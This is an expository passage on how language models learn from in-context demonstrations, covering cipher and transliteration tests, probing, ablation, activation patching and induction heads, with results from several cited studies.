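In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out that the test with arbitrary numbers has a weakness because the reviews are still readable English. A model can recognise sentiment analysis from them and use what it knows about sentiment to work out what the numbers mean. They therefore kept the labels unchanged and scrambled the inputs.

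The reversible cipher gives each chosen token one fixed substitute. Every "school" in the prompt, including any in the query, might become "apple", for example. The irreversible version gives each occurrence of "school" a new random substitute, so there is no rule to discover. Both versions replace the same tokens and leave the same ones readable. Task recognition should therefore help equally with both, and any advantage of the reversible cipher is an estimate of how much the model learns from the prompt.

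Fang and colleagues swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency, because models handle common tokens better. They also favoured demonstrations that contained the query's substituted tokens, because a model can't learn a substitution that doesn't appear in the prompt.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with 20 demonstrations, first for the irreversible cipher and then for the reversible one. The percentage after each dataset name is the share of the vocabulary that the cipher replaced.

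| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon, product reviews (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag, sentence endings (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande, pronouns (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

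All four models scored higher with the reversible cipher on both kinds of reviews, by 3.0 to 7.6 points. On the other two datasets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 9.5. On HellaSwag, OLMo scored close to the 25% expected from guessing under both ciphers, so its tiny difference there is weak evidence about learning.

More demonstrations increased the reversible cipher's advantage on some tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with 50 on Amazon reviews, but shrank from 2.5 to 0.8 on HellaSwag. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had higher accuracy overall but no larger gap between the ciphers, which doesn't fit the earlier conclusion that task learning depends on model size.

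A model could benefit from the reversible cipher without deciphering anything. If "today" always replaces "love", the model can learn that "today" goes with positive reviews without recovering the original word. This is still learning from the prompt, but it is simpler than deciphering. Fang and colleagues looked for signs of deciphering by reading the model's intermediate layers as if they were its last. As a substitute recurred, Llama-3.1-8B came to rank it above the original word, but the irreversible cipher showed no such trend. Repetition alone might explain this difference, since only the reversible cipher repeats the same substitute.

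Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, used almost no meaningful text. In one of their tests, each demonstration was a string of random words with an arbitrary label determined by which of two marker words the string contained. The experimenters paired markers with labels at random, so the model can't have memorised the pairings. Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, answered 97.5% correctly when the strings contained only markers. Adding ten irrelevant words to each string lowered its accuracy to 65.7% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 100% to 71.8%. So even very small models can learn an arbitrary pairing from a prompt if the pairing is simple and easy to find.

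The models were much worse at finding an item by its position. When the rule was to repeat the word at a given position in a list of four, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.1% for the last word and 87.8% for the first, but only 40.0% for the second. Transliteration similarly requires the model to keep track of which input letter comes next.

Niu and colleagues also found that familiarity affects even plain copying. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters continued a repeated sequence of common words almost perfectly, but they were less accurate with rarer tokens, and neither longer training nor a larger model closed the gap. This fits Petty and colleagues' finding that a model can fail to output a spelling given in the prompt.

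### Shuffled pairs and an invented alphabet

A test for transliteration can follow the same logic, keeping the query *rim* and changing only the answers in the demonstrations. In the invented code below, m always becomes ф, i becomes ю, r becomes щ, d becomes ж and o becomes э.

| Demonstrations | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: mir → мир, dom → дом | рим | рим |
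| Shuffled: mir → дом, dom → мир | рим | No consistent rule to apply |
| Invented code: mir → фющ, dom → жэф | рим | щюф |

Correct pairs can't show whether a model is recognising a known task or learning a new mapping. In the shuffled prompt, m would have to become д in one word and р in the other, so a model that relied on the pairs alone would have no rule for *rim*. But every answer is still a short Cyrillic word, so a model that wrote *rim* or an English sentence zero-shot might now answer in Cyrillic, and its score could improve for that reason alone. It could still translate the word as обод instead of transliterating it. If the model writes рим after shuffled demonstrations, it has transliterated the word using letter correspondences from its weights.

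A wrong answer after shuffling would be harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues treat recognition as ignoring which output is paired with which input, but a Bayesian recogniser would take the pairing into account. A negative label on a positive review is unusual, whereas mir → дом is almost impossible as a transliteration and would be strong evidence against that task. Shuffled pairs could therefore make a model answer wrongly even if it learns nothing from correct pairs. Random labels may do more damage here than in classification, for reasons unrelated to task learning.

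If the model succeeds, the invented code gives a clearer result. Nothing in the model's knowledge of Russian would lead it to щюф, so that answer must come from the prompt. Failure would show only that the model couldn't learn this code from these pairs, perhaps because its tokeniser obscured the individual letters or because real Russian spelling influenced it too strongly. A version of Fang and colleagues' control would help here too. It would give each letter a new random substitute every time it occurs. The comparison should measure the character error rates of both sets of answers against the consistent code, using only queries whose letters all occur in the demonstrations.

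### Recognising the task and still learning from it

A model can recognise a known task and learn a new mapping within one word. Suppose the query is *xor*, for хор ("choir"). A model that recognises transliteration might still read x as кс, as in *taxi*. The demonstration xleb → хлеб ("bread") shows that x stands for х in this prompt. The model can take the mapping for x from the demonstration and the mappings for o and r from its weights.

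Evidence on choosing demonstrations fits this distinction. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that examples similar to the query didn't improve a model's ability to recognise the task, but Long and colleagues found that they improved the choice among valid answers. For *zima*, replacing dom → дом with roza → роза ("rose") would supply both missing letters, з and а. This change should make little difference to a model that only needs to recognise transliteration, but could help one that doesn't know those letters.

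The two processes may use different parts of the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes them to separate sets of attention heads and tests this by removing the heads. For prompts that combine two tasks, it reports that recognition heads keep track of the whole prompt, while learning heads specialised for each task use labels from the demonstrations to promote the right answer.

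How sharp the distinction is depends on what counts as a task. If "transliteration with x for х" is a task of its own, then learning the letter pair is recognising a more specific task. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) describes even adaptation to flipped labels as Bayesian updating, and Pan and colleagues concede that some of what they measured as learning might be an advanced form of recognition. (Other theories liken such adaptation to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training.) This redescription is hardest to apply to the invented alphabet, because there are more than 28 million ways to assign five Latin letters to different letters of the Russian alphabet, and the training data is unlikely to have included them all. A model that answers щюф may have recognised that the prompt uses some letter code, but it still had to learn the particular code.

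## How explanations are tested inside a model

Shuffled pairs and an invented alphabet can show whether a model used the letter pairs in its prompt, but not which parts of the model used them to produce the answer. To find out, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers its parts produce while it processes a prompt. They use attention maps, linear probes and the logit lens to examine these numbers without changing them. With other methods, they change some of the numbers and measure the effect on the output.

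### Reading activations

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives to each position. Researchers run the model on a prompt, record the weights *A*(*i*, *j*) and plot them as a grid, with a row for each position *i* and a column for each position *j*. If the prompt is "mir → мир, dom → дом, rim →", the map might show that a head at the final arrow gives 60% of its weight to мир, but it doesn't show what information the head takes from that position.

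A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can read a given fact from the residual stream. Researchers label a set of prompts, for example as transliteration or translation, and record the residual stream *x* at one layer for each prompt. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*w* · *x* + *b*

is positive for transliteration and negative for translation, and test the probe on new prompts.

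A probe that separates few-shot prompts from zero-shot ones would prove little, because it could be detecting the Cyrillic letters in the demonstrations. A probe that separates transliteration from translation into Russian avoids this problem, since the demonstrations for both tasks have Cyrillic answers. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

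High probe accuracy can also result from overfitting. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts from the same sentences in Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from near chance to near perfect in the later layers. In Aya-Expanse-8B, it was high in most layers. They think this probably reflects overfitting, because their other measures separated the scripts only in later layers.

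The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. For the query *rim*, the lens might rank Latin *r* first at layer 20 and Cyrillic *р* first at layer 28. Fang and colleagues used it to look for deciphered words. Gurgurov and colleagues used it on transliteration prompts with five demonstrations and found Latin spellings in the later layers even when the target script was not Latin.

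They treat this as evidence of what one can decode from a layer, not of what causes the answer. Training doesn't prepare the intermediate layers to be read this way, so the lens can produce nonsense at an early layer that does contain the relevant information. The lens also shows fragments that are hard to read when the tokeniser splits letters into bytes, the units in which computers store text, as Llama 3's does with Devanagari.

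### Removing parts of the computation

Ablation tests a component by removing its contribution and measuring how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

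Suppose a head's output is 5 on ordinary prompts and 7 on transliteration prompts. Zero ablation removes all 7, including the 5 that later layers may need for every task. Mean ablation over ordinary prompts replaces the 7 with the average of 5, which removes only the extra 2. If researchers averaged over transliteration prompts instead, the average would be 7 and the ablation would leave the task information untouched. Researchers therefore need to average over many different tasks to test for task information.

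Researchers can also block attention between chosen positions. They set the score for a pair of positions to minus infinity before the head turns its scores into weights, which makes the weight for that pair zero. The other weights grow so that the total is still 1. A head that gave 0.5 to мир, 0.3 to дом and 0.2 to everything else would give 0.6 to дом and 0.4 to the rest once мир was blocked. This shift can change the answer by itself, so a useful control is to block a similar amount of weight at positions that shouldn't matter.

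Even when researchers block attention from the final arrow to the demonstrations, information can still move from мир to the letters of *rim*, and from there to the arrow. To cut the demonstrations off completely, they have to block both routes at every layer, after which the model should answer much as it does zero-shot. They can also block only the Latin inputs or only the Cyrillic answers to see which matter more, although later positions in the demonstrations may already hold information from the blocked positions.

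### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt that produces the right answer, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt that doesn't, and record the output.
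3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved clean one.

In one example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". A third run uses the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run. If the model then produces "Paris" instead of "Rome", that value carried information about the landmark. Researchers repeat the third run for each layer, position or head to find where the information is.

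Patching can locate only information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that comparing the Colosseum sentence with an Italian version would locate information about the prompt's language, while comparing it with a sentence about the Louvre would locate information about the landmark. In transliteration, comparing correct pairs with shuffled ones would locate information about the pairing, and comparing Cyrillic answers with Greek ones would locate information about the script.

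The usual measure of success is recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the score of the answer in that run. In a study of demonstrations, the few-shot run is the clean one and the zero-shot run the corrupted one. One possible score is the log-odds of Cyrillic р against Latin *r*, which equals the difference between their logits. Suppose it is −2 without examples, +3 with them and +1 after patching:

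(1 − (−2)) ÷ (3 − (−2)) = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

The patch restored 60% of the demonstrations' effect, a recovery of 0.6. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the whole effect. The value falls below 0 if the patch makes the answer worse and exceeds 1 if the patch has a larger effect than the demonstrations.

The recovery for the same patch depends on the score used. If only р and *r* are possible, the three log-odds correspond to probabilities of 12%, 95% and 73% for р, which gives a recovery of 0.73. If the score is whether the model picks р, recovery is 1.

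Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. Components add their contributions to the logits, so a head that adds 2 to one of the two logits changes the difference by 2, whatever its starting value. The same addition could change the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability can miss heads that lower the right answer's score, because a probability already near zero can hardly fall further.

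The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that damages the model might make р and *r* equally unlikely, which would raise the log-odds from −2 to 0. Recovery would be 0.4, even though the patch carried no information about transliteration. Checking the scores of р and *r* separately would reveal the problem.

### Adding a vector

Instead of replacing an activation, researchers can add a vector *v* to the residual stream:

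new *x* = *x* + *α* · *v*

Researchers often compute *v* by averaging the activations over prompts of one kind and subtracting the average over prompts of another. Gurgurov and colleagues subtracted the average for native-script sentences from the average for the same sentences in Latin letters. Adding the result pushed a model's answers towards Latin script, and subtracting it pushed them towards other scripts. The same vector can be used on many prompts, and it is added to the existing activation rather than replacing it.

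The strength *α* needs tuning. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave small models unfinished patterns of three arbitrary words, whose last word had to repeat either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Wessel added a vector taken from 10-shot prompts to Gemma 2-2B while the model worked on prompts with no examples. The vector barely helped at its original strength, worked well at 25 times that strength, and worked much less well at 100 times. An ordinary prompt is unlikely to produce such a strong signal, so success at 25 times the original strength is weaker evidence about how the unmodified model works than success at the original strength would be.

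### Patching from a few-shot run into a zero-shot run

Ordinary patching works best with prompts of equal length, in which every position has a counterpart. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing key words with similar ones that have the same number of tokens. Adding random noise to the embeddings instead can disrupt parts of the model unrelated to the question. In GPT-2 small, they found that noise disrupted attention patterns that remained intact when they swapped names.

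A few-shot prompt and a zero-shot prompt don't match in this way. Counting each letter, arrow and comma as one token, "mir → мир, dom → дом, rim →" has 20 tokens, while "rim →" has 4. When two texts differ in length, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, copies activations position by position from the start until the shorter text ends. Here, that would replace the activations for "rim →" with those for "mir →", the start of the first demonstration.

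Aligning the prompts on the query fixes this, because the final arrow in the zero-shot prompt then receives activations from the final arrow in the few-shot prompt. The other 16 tokens in the few-shot prompt still have no counterpart, so heads that act at those positions can't be patched into the zero-shot run, and Wessel could not test one group of heads on prompts without examples.

Another difficulty is that the activation copied from the donor, the run that supplies it, may already contain the answer. By the last layer, the residual stream at the final arrow of the few-shot run holds everything the model needs to write р. Copying it into the zero-shot run would therefore give a recovery of 1, whatever mechanism produced the answer.

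Donors with different queries help to rule this out. Suppose the zero-shot prompt is just "rim →".

| Donor prompt | Output if the patch carries the finished answer | If it carries the task | If it carries only a preference for Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| mir → мир, dom → дом, rim → | рим | рим | Perhaps рим |
| les → лес, dub → дуб, kot → | кот | рим | Perhaps рим |
| water → вода, forest → лес, salt → | соль | обод | Perhaps рим |

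The first donor can't distinguish the three possibilities. The second has a different query and shares no letters with *rim*, so if the patched model writes рим, the patch has not simply supplied a finished answer. The third demonstrates translation into Russian instead, and gives a different output in each column.

Wessel used similar controls. One set of donors followed the same rule as the matched donors but shared no words with the target. Donors for the rival rule changed the completion of the same unfinished pattern from A to B.

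An intervention might also help just by disturbing the model. To test this, Wessel patched an equal number of random heads from outside the suspected group and added random vectors of the same size as the real one. Without examples in the prompt, neither control helped nearly as much as the real intervention.

Researchers can keep the two prompts the same length by comparing correct demonstrations with ones whose outputs have been shuffled. But both prompts then contain demonstrations, so the patch measures the effect of pairing inputs with the correct outputs, not the effect of having examples.

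### Why restoring and removing can disagree

Patching a few-shot activation into a zero-shot run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Ablating a component in the few-shot run tests whether that component is necessary for the answer, as does patching its zero-shot activation into the few-shot run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two patching directions are not symmetric.

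Suppose a model needs two heads to answer correctly, one that supplies the task and another that supplies the script. Restoring only one head does not recover the correct answer, but removing either one prevents it. If both heads instead supply the same information, restoring either one is enough, and removing only one changes nothing. A study that used only one kind of test could therefore miss both heads.

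Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is, because some heads become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit of р would lower the logit by only 0.6.

Patching heads and zeroing them both matter as tests because they can give different results. When Gurgurov and colleagues patched five heads of Llama-3.1-8B at every step, all its answers to romanised Hindi questions switched to Devanagari. When they zeroed the ten most important heads on Devanagari questions, 80% of the answers stayed in Devanagari. Five heads were therefore enough to switch the script, but even the larger group was mostly unnecessary for keeping it.

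Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the disagreement, which they call the interaction. For demonstrations, it becomes:

interaction = few-shot − restored − removed + zero-shot

"Restored" is the score of the zero-shot run with the few-shot activation patched in, and "removed" is the score of the few-shot run with the zero-shot activation patched in. Suppose the patch raises the log-odds by 3, from −2 to +1, as before, but the reverse patch lowers them by only 1, from +3 to +2. The interaction is then 3 − 1 − 2 + (−2) = −2. A negative interaction is consistent with a component that has backups, because the rest of the few-shot run can partly compensate for its removal.

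The interaction can be larger when the activations in the two runs are further apart. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads in GPT-2 small by patching in each direction. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed in a single word, but only 0.509 on a task about names in a sentence, where every name was replaced. Adding demonstrations changes a prompt far more than replacing one word does, so researchers studying few-shot prompting have good reason to patch in both directions.

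A successful patch doesn't show where the computation happened, because the patched activation already reflects earlier processing. An activation from layer 20 of the few-shot run, for example, includes the demonstrations' effects on the 19 layers before it.

### Scoring words of several tokens

The log-odds of р against *r* measure the choice of script as well as the choice of letter. Suppose a patch adds 3 to the logit of every Cyrillic token. The log-odds rise from −2 to +1 and recovery is again 0.6, even though the patch carried no information about which letter to write. Comparing р with another Cyrillic letter, such as п, would reveal this, because their log-odds would not change. Gurgurov and colleagues deliberately measured script alone, by comparing all tokens that begin with a native-script character with all tokens that begin with a Latin one.

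Some tokenisers make the first token even less informative. Computers usually store each Devanagari letter as three bytes, and the standard consonants all share the first two. If a tokeniser splits letters into bytes, a model can get the first token right for almost any word that begins with a consonant.

Accuracy on later tokens can be equally misleading. Wessel also tested Gemma 2-2B on a puzzle in which only the first letter changes, so *b c d* becomes *a c d*. With two examples, the model got the first letter right 23.6% of the time and the third letter right every time, but it got the whole answer right only 17.6% of the time.

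A transliteration study should let the patched model write the whole word, then report exact-match accuracy and character error rate (CER). A patch that changes the output from *rim* to рым lowers CER but leaves exact match at zero. *Translation Heads* (2026) similarly uses token probabilities to locate heads in Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, but uses BLEU scores of whole translations to test whether steering those heads works.

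Experimenters who test a whole word must also decide how long to keep patching. After the first token, р is part of the text, and the model may continue in Cyrillic without further patching or may switch back. When Gurgurov and colleagues patched their five heads only at the first token, 36% of the answers switched to Devanagari. When they patched throughout the answer, all of them did.

### From a successful intervention to a causal claim

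A successful intervention shows how the altered model behaves, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that this does not necessarily confirm the proposed explanation of the unmodified model.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions that connect the two. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for every causal route, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the score reflects the property under study. Measuring letter choice by the log-odds of р against *r* would violate the third assumption. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, but Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and don't claim they represent the field.

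Dormant routes are a particular concern when patching between few-shot and zero-shot runs, because the patch mixes activations in a way that no ordinary prompt does. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such routes in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The routes stayed inactive on all the test prompts, but an intervention could switch them on. Liu and Chen then turned the routes off again to identify which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

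In every model, two standard measures of how far an altered activation lies from normal ones did worse than chance at identifying the false successes on a task about pronouns.

The results for the unmodified models were less worrying. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units behaving abnormally. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, using a method that searches for a direction that changes the answer after the researchers have excluded the most likely directions. Liu and Chen did not test few-shot prompts, and their check can miss routes in which every unit stays within its normal range.

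*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for combined evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. For transliteration, the new examples should include words, and ideally scripts, that the researchers did not use to choose the heads.

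## Induction heads: matching and copying from the examples

The simplest way for a model to use its demonstrations would be to copy from them. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and then another "Mrs", the head raises the logit of "Dursley". This mechanism explains well how transformers continue repeated text. Transliterating *rim* as рим requires more than this kind of copying, because рим appears nowhere in the prompt.

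### The circuit and its score

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. To attend to "Dursley" because "Mrs" came before it, the head needs a record of the preceding token at that position, and the embedding of "Dursley" doesn't contain one. Treating each word as a single token, the circuit works like this:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The position of "Dursley" now also carries "Mrs".
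2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with the record at each earlier position. The match is at "Dursley", so that position gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head's output raises the logit of the token at that position, "Dursley".

If *t*_j is the token at position *j*, an induction head at position *i* attends to positions where

*t*_(j−1) = *t*_i

and promotes *t*_j. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it also works on random sequences that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in a two-layer transformer without MLPs and traced it in the weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the repetition continued,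 and it must raise that token's logit.

The usual induction score measures only the attention. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, calculate it by showing a model a sequence of *N* = 1,000 common tokens twice:

induction score = 1/(*N* − 1) · Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − *N* + 1), summed from *i* = *N* + 1 to 2*N* − 1

For the sequence A B C A B C, *N* is 3. The second A, at position 4, should attend to the first B, at position 2, and the second B should attend to the first C. A head that gives these positions weights of 0.9 and 0.7 scores 0.8. The score doesn't measure whether the head then copies the token it attends to.

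### Literal induction on the query rim

Suppose every character in "mir → мир, dom → дом, rim →" is one token. The table shows what literal induction would promote at each step if the model had written everything correctly up to that point.

| Written so far | Latest token | What followed it earlier | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | → | м and д | р |
| р | р | A comma | и |
| ри | и | р | м |
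| рим | м | и and a comma | A comma |

Literal induction promotes the wrong letter every time the model needs a letter, and on its own it would repeat мир or дом. But both of its candidates for the first token are Cyrillic, and it also promotes ending the answer with a comma, as the demonstrations do. This could help a small model that answers in English sentences zero-shot.

Induction heads could also cause the copying error in which a model repeats an answer from the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found a similar error in the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once induction heads had formed during training, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

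In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) found heads that appear to match more than one token, which they call n-gram heads. They trained small transformers on strings from artificial languages, with a new language in each prompt. In an eight-layer model with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. Together, they give each position a record of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to whatever had followed the current pair of tokens earlier, so that A B C … A B leads to C.

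Attention maps alone are weak evidence, but a larger transformer's predictions were closer to those of a program that counts three-token sequences than to the true probabilities. The researchers also built fixed n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters, which reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6.7%. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that transformers without MLPs learn such matching in steps, predicting first from overall token frequencies, then from the last token, and then from the last two.

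For *rim*, a longer match makes the error worse. The prompt ends in "m →", which occurred earlier only in dom → дом, so a head that matches two tokens promotes only д. A longer match would help if the prompt listed letter pairs instead of words. In "m=м, i=и, r=р, r=", matching the equals sign alone gives three candidates, while matching "r=" gives only р. If a small model tested on both formats succeeded with letter pairs but failed with whole words, its difficulty would probably be aligning the letters rather than copying them.

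Induction heads needn't insist on an exact match. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer transformer can give every earlier position a weight that grows with the number of matching context tokens. In a simplified form:

weight = e^(*β* × number of matches)

Each position adds its weight to the total for the token it holds, and dividing these totals by their sum gives the predicted probabilities. With two context tokens and *β* = 2, a position has a weight of 1 with no matches, 7.4 with one and 54.6 with two. At the end of the running prompt, д would get a probability of 65%, м 10% and р about 1%. р would get any probability only because it occurs once in the prompt.

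If the query is *zima*, the total for з is zero because з doesn't appear in the context. D'Angelo and colleagues show that a marker at the start of the text lets the model add a small constant to every token's total. This makes the total for з nonzero, but no higher than the total for ж or any other absent token. Their trained transformers learned the predicted attention patterns, though on artificial symbol sequences rather than language.

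### Looser matches

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models also match tokens that are merely similar:

[A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* ≈ A and B\* ≈ B

They illustrated this with heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters that also passed the test on random tokens. They gave the model one sentence in English, French and German. As the model processed the later versions, one head attended to the words in earlier versions that matched the meaning of what came next, even where the word order differed. Another head handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "June grape: 1", in which the number depends on the categories of the two words together. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the right combination. The researchers hand-picked these heads from one model, which isn't small, and didn't ablate them.

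A head like the translation head could track the model's position in the query. After the model has written р, the head could match it with the r in *rim*, attend to the next letter, i, and help produce и. In the notation above, A\* is r, B\* is i, A is р and B is и. The similarity between r and р and the conversion of i to и both come from the weights, not from мир or дом, so the demonstrations would only have made clear that the task is transliteration.

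A looser match could also retrieve letters from the demonstrations, but only with a good deal of preparation. The pair mir → мир contains the required р, but it doesn't directly follow r, so a record of the previous token doesn't help. The р comes four tokens after r because the word has three letters and is followed by an arrow. In roza → роза it would come five tokens later, and a romanisation like *shch* for щ would change the distance again.

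Other parts of the model would have to record, at the р in мир, that it stands for r, and at the final arrow, that r is the next letter to convert. A head that matched these two records would attend to р and could then copy it as usual. This would also work for the invented alphabet, where the head would retrieve щ for r, but a head that relied on familiar letter similarities would fail there.

None of these studies tested for such records in a model that was transliterating. Building them requires tracking positions, which was difficult for Llama-3.1-8B in the tests by Niu and colleagues.

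For *zima*, the same matching could retrieve и and м, but even the loosest match would find no counterpart for z or a in either demonstration.

### Copying a whole word

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models copy whole words and individual tokens with largely separate heads. They studied four models with 6.9 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. To find the heads that copy words, they repeated a sequence of random tokens that ended in a multi-token word, such as *waxwing* (*w*, *ax*, *wing*). They then patched each head's output, just before the word's second occurrence, into a run whose first half contained different tokens.

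If the patch made *ax* more probable, the head had affected a token two steps ahead, which suggests that it carried the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call such heads concept induction heads. Token induction heads instead raised the probability of the next random token.

The researchers next gave the models lists of ten words, followed by the start of a matching list. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads lowered accuracy when the matching list contained translations, synonyms or antonyms, but not when it repeated the words exactly. Ablating token heads stopped the model from copying random tokens but left translation largely intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because each kind of head can copy them. The results for ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

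Concept heads seem to carry meaning in a form that a model can express in several languages. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt with five Spanish–Italian word pairs and patched them into one with Japanese–Chinese pairs. Llama-2-7B then wrote the word from the first prompt in Chinese. The study distinguishes these heads from function-vector heads, which carry the task and which some researchers describe as doing induction over abstract variables.

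Although transliteration depends on spelling, a head that carries meaning could still help produce зима from *zima*. The head would carry the idea of winter from the query to the arrow, and later layers would produce the Russian word, with the letters з and а coming from the model's knowledge of Russian spelling. This would work only for words the model knows, and it could translate *rim* as обод instead of transliterating it.

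Researchers could test this with invented words. If ablating concept heads lowered accuracy on *zima* but not on a made-up name like *zirma*, the model would probably have been using meaning to spell the real word. Ablating token heads wouldn't test letter mapping in the same way, because those heads copy tokens unchanged, and an *r* copied from the query would still be a Latin letter.

### Late-token loss and few-shot accuracy

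Olsson and colleagues made a much broader claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at two points in a text:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A negative score means the model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones.

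"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, the same short period in which the models became much better at predicting tokens late in the context. Before this period, the loss at position 500 was less than 0.15 nats lower than at position 50. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower, so the models gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

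One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much of the advantage. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token, one-layer models gained the advantage too. In small models without MLPs, which had at most six layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the advantage. The researchers considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they ran none on their full-scale models.

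This is good evidence about the very small models, but it concerns late-token loss rather than few-shot accuracy. Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so a model can become much better at predicting "Dursley" without being able to transliterate words. The advantage at token 500 was also about the same across model sizes, whereas Brown and colleagues found that the gain from demonstrations often grew with size.

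### More induction heads without better answers

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether strengthening induction improves few-shot performance. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text alone and others on ordinary text mixed with copying exercises. In the main version, each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They used the same amount of computation to train all models of the same size.

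At 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the exercises produced induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them, but few-shot accuracy was about the same as without them. The tests included 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the alphabetically first item, with ten demonstrations each. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on these tasks.

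That last result is weaker evidence against induction than it seems, because the 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text had more heads with a positive induction score than the comparison model trained on copying (12 against 6, by Sabry and Belz's count). The ordinary-text model also predicted ordinary text better, perhaps because the copying exercises had displaced some of that text in the other models. The results at the two smaller sizes are therefore clearer evidence that more induction activity does not necessarily improve few-shot accuracy.

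Sabry and Belz also ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer (at least one per layer) and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy on the 19 tasks.

| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With copying exercises: induction heads removed | With copying exercises: random heads removed |
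|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

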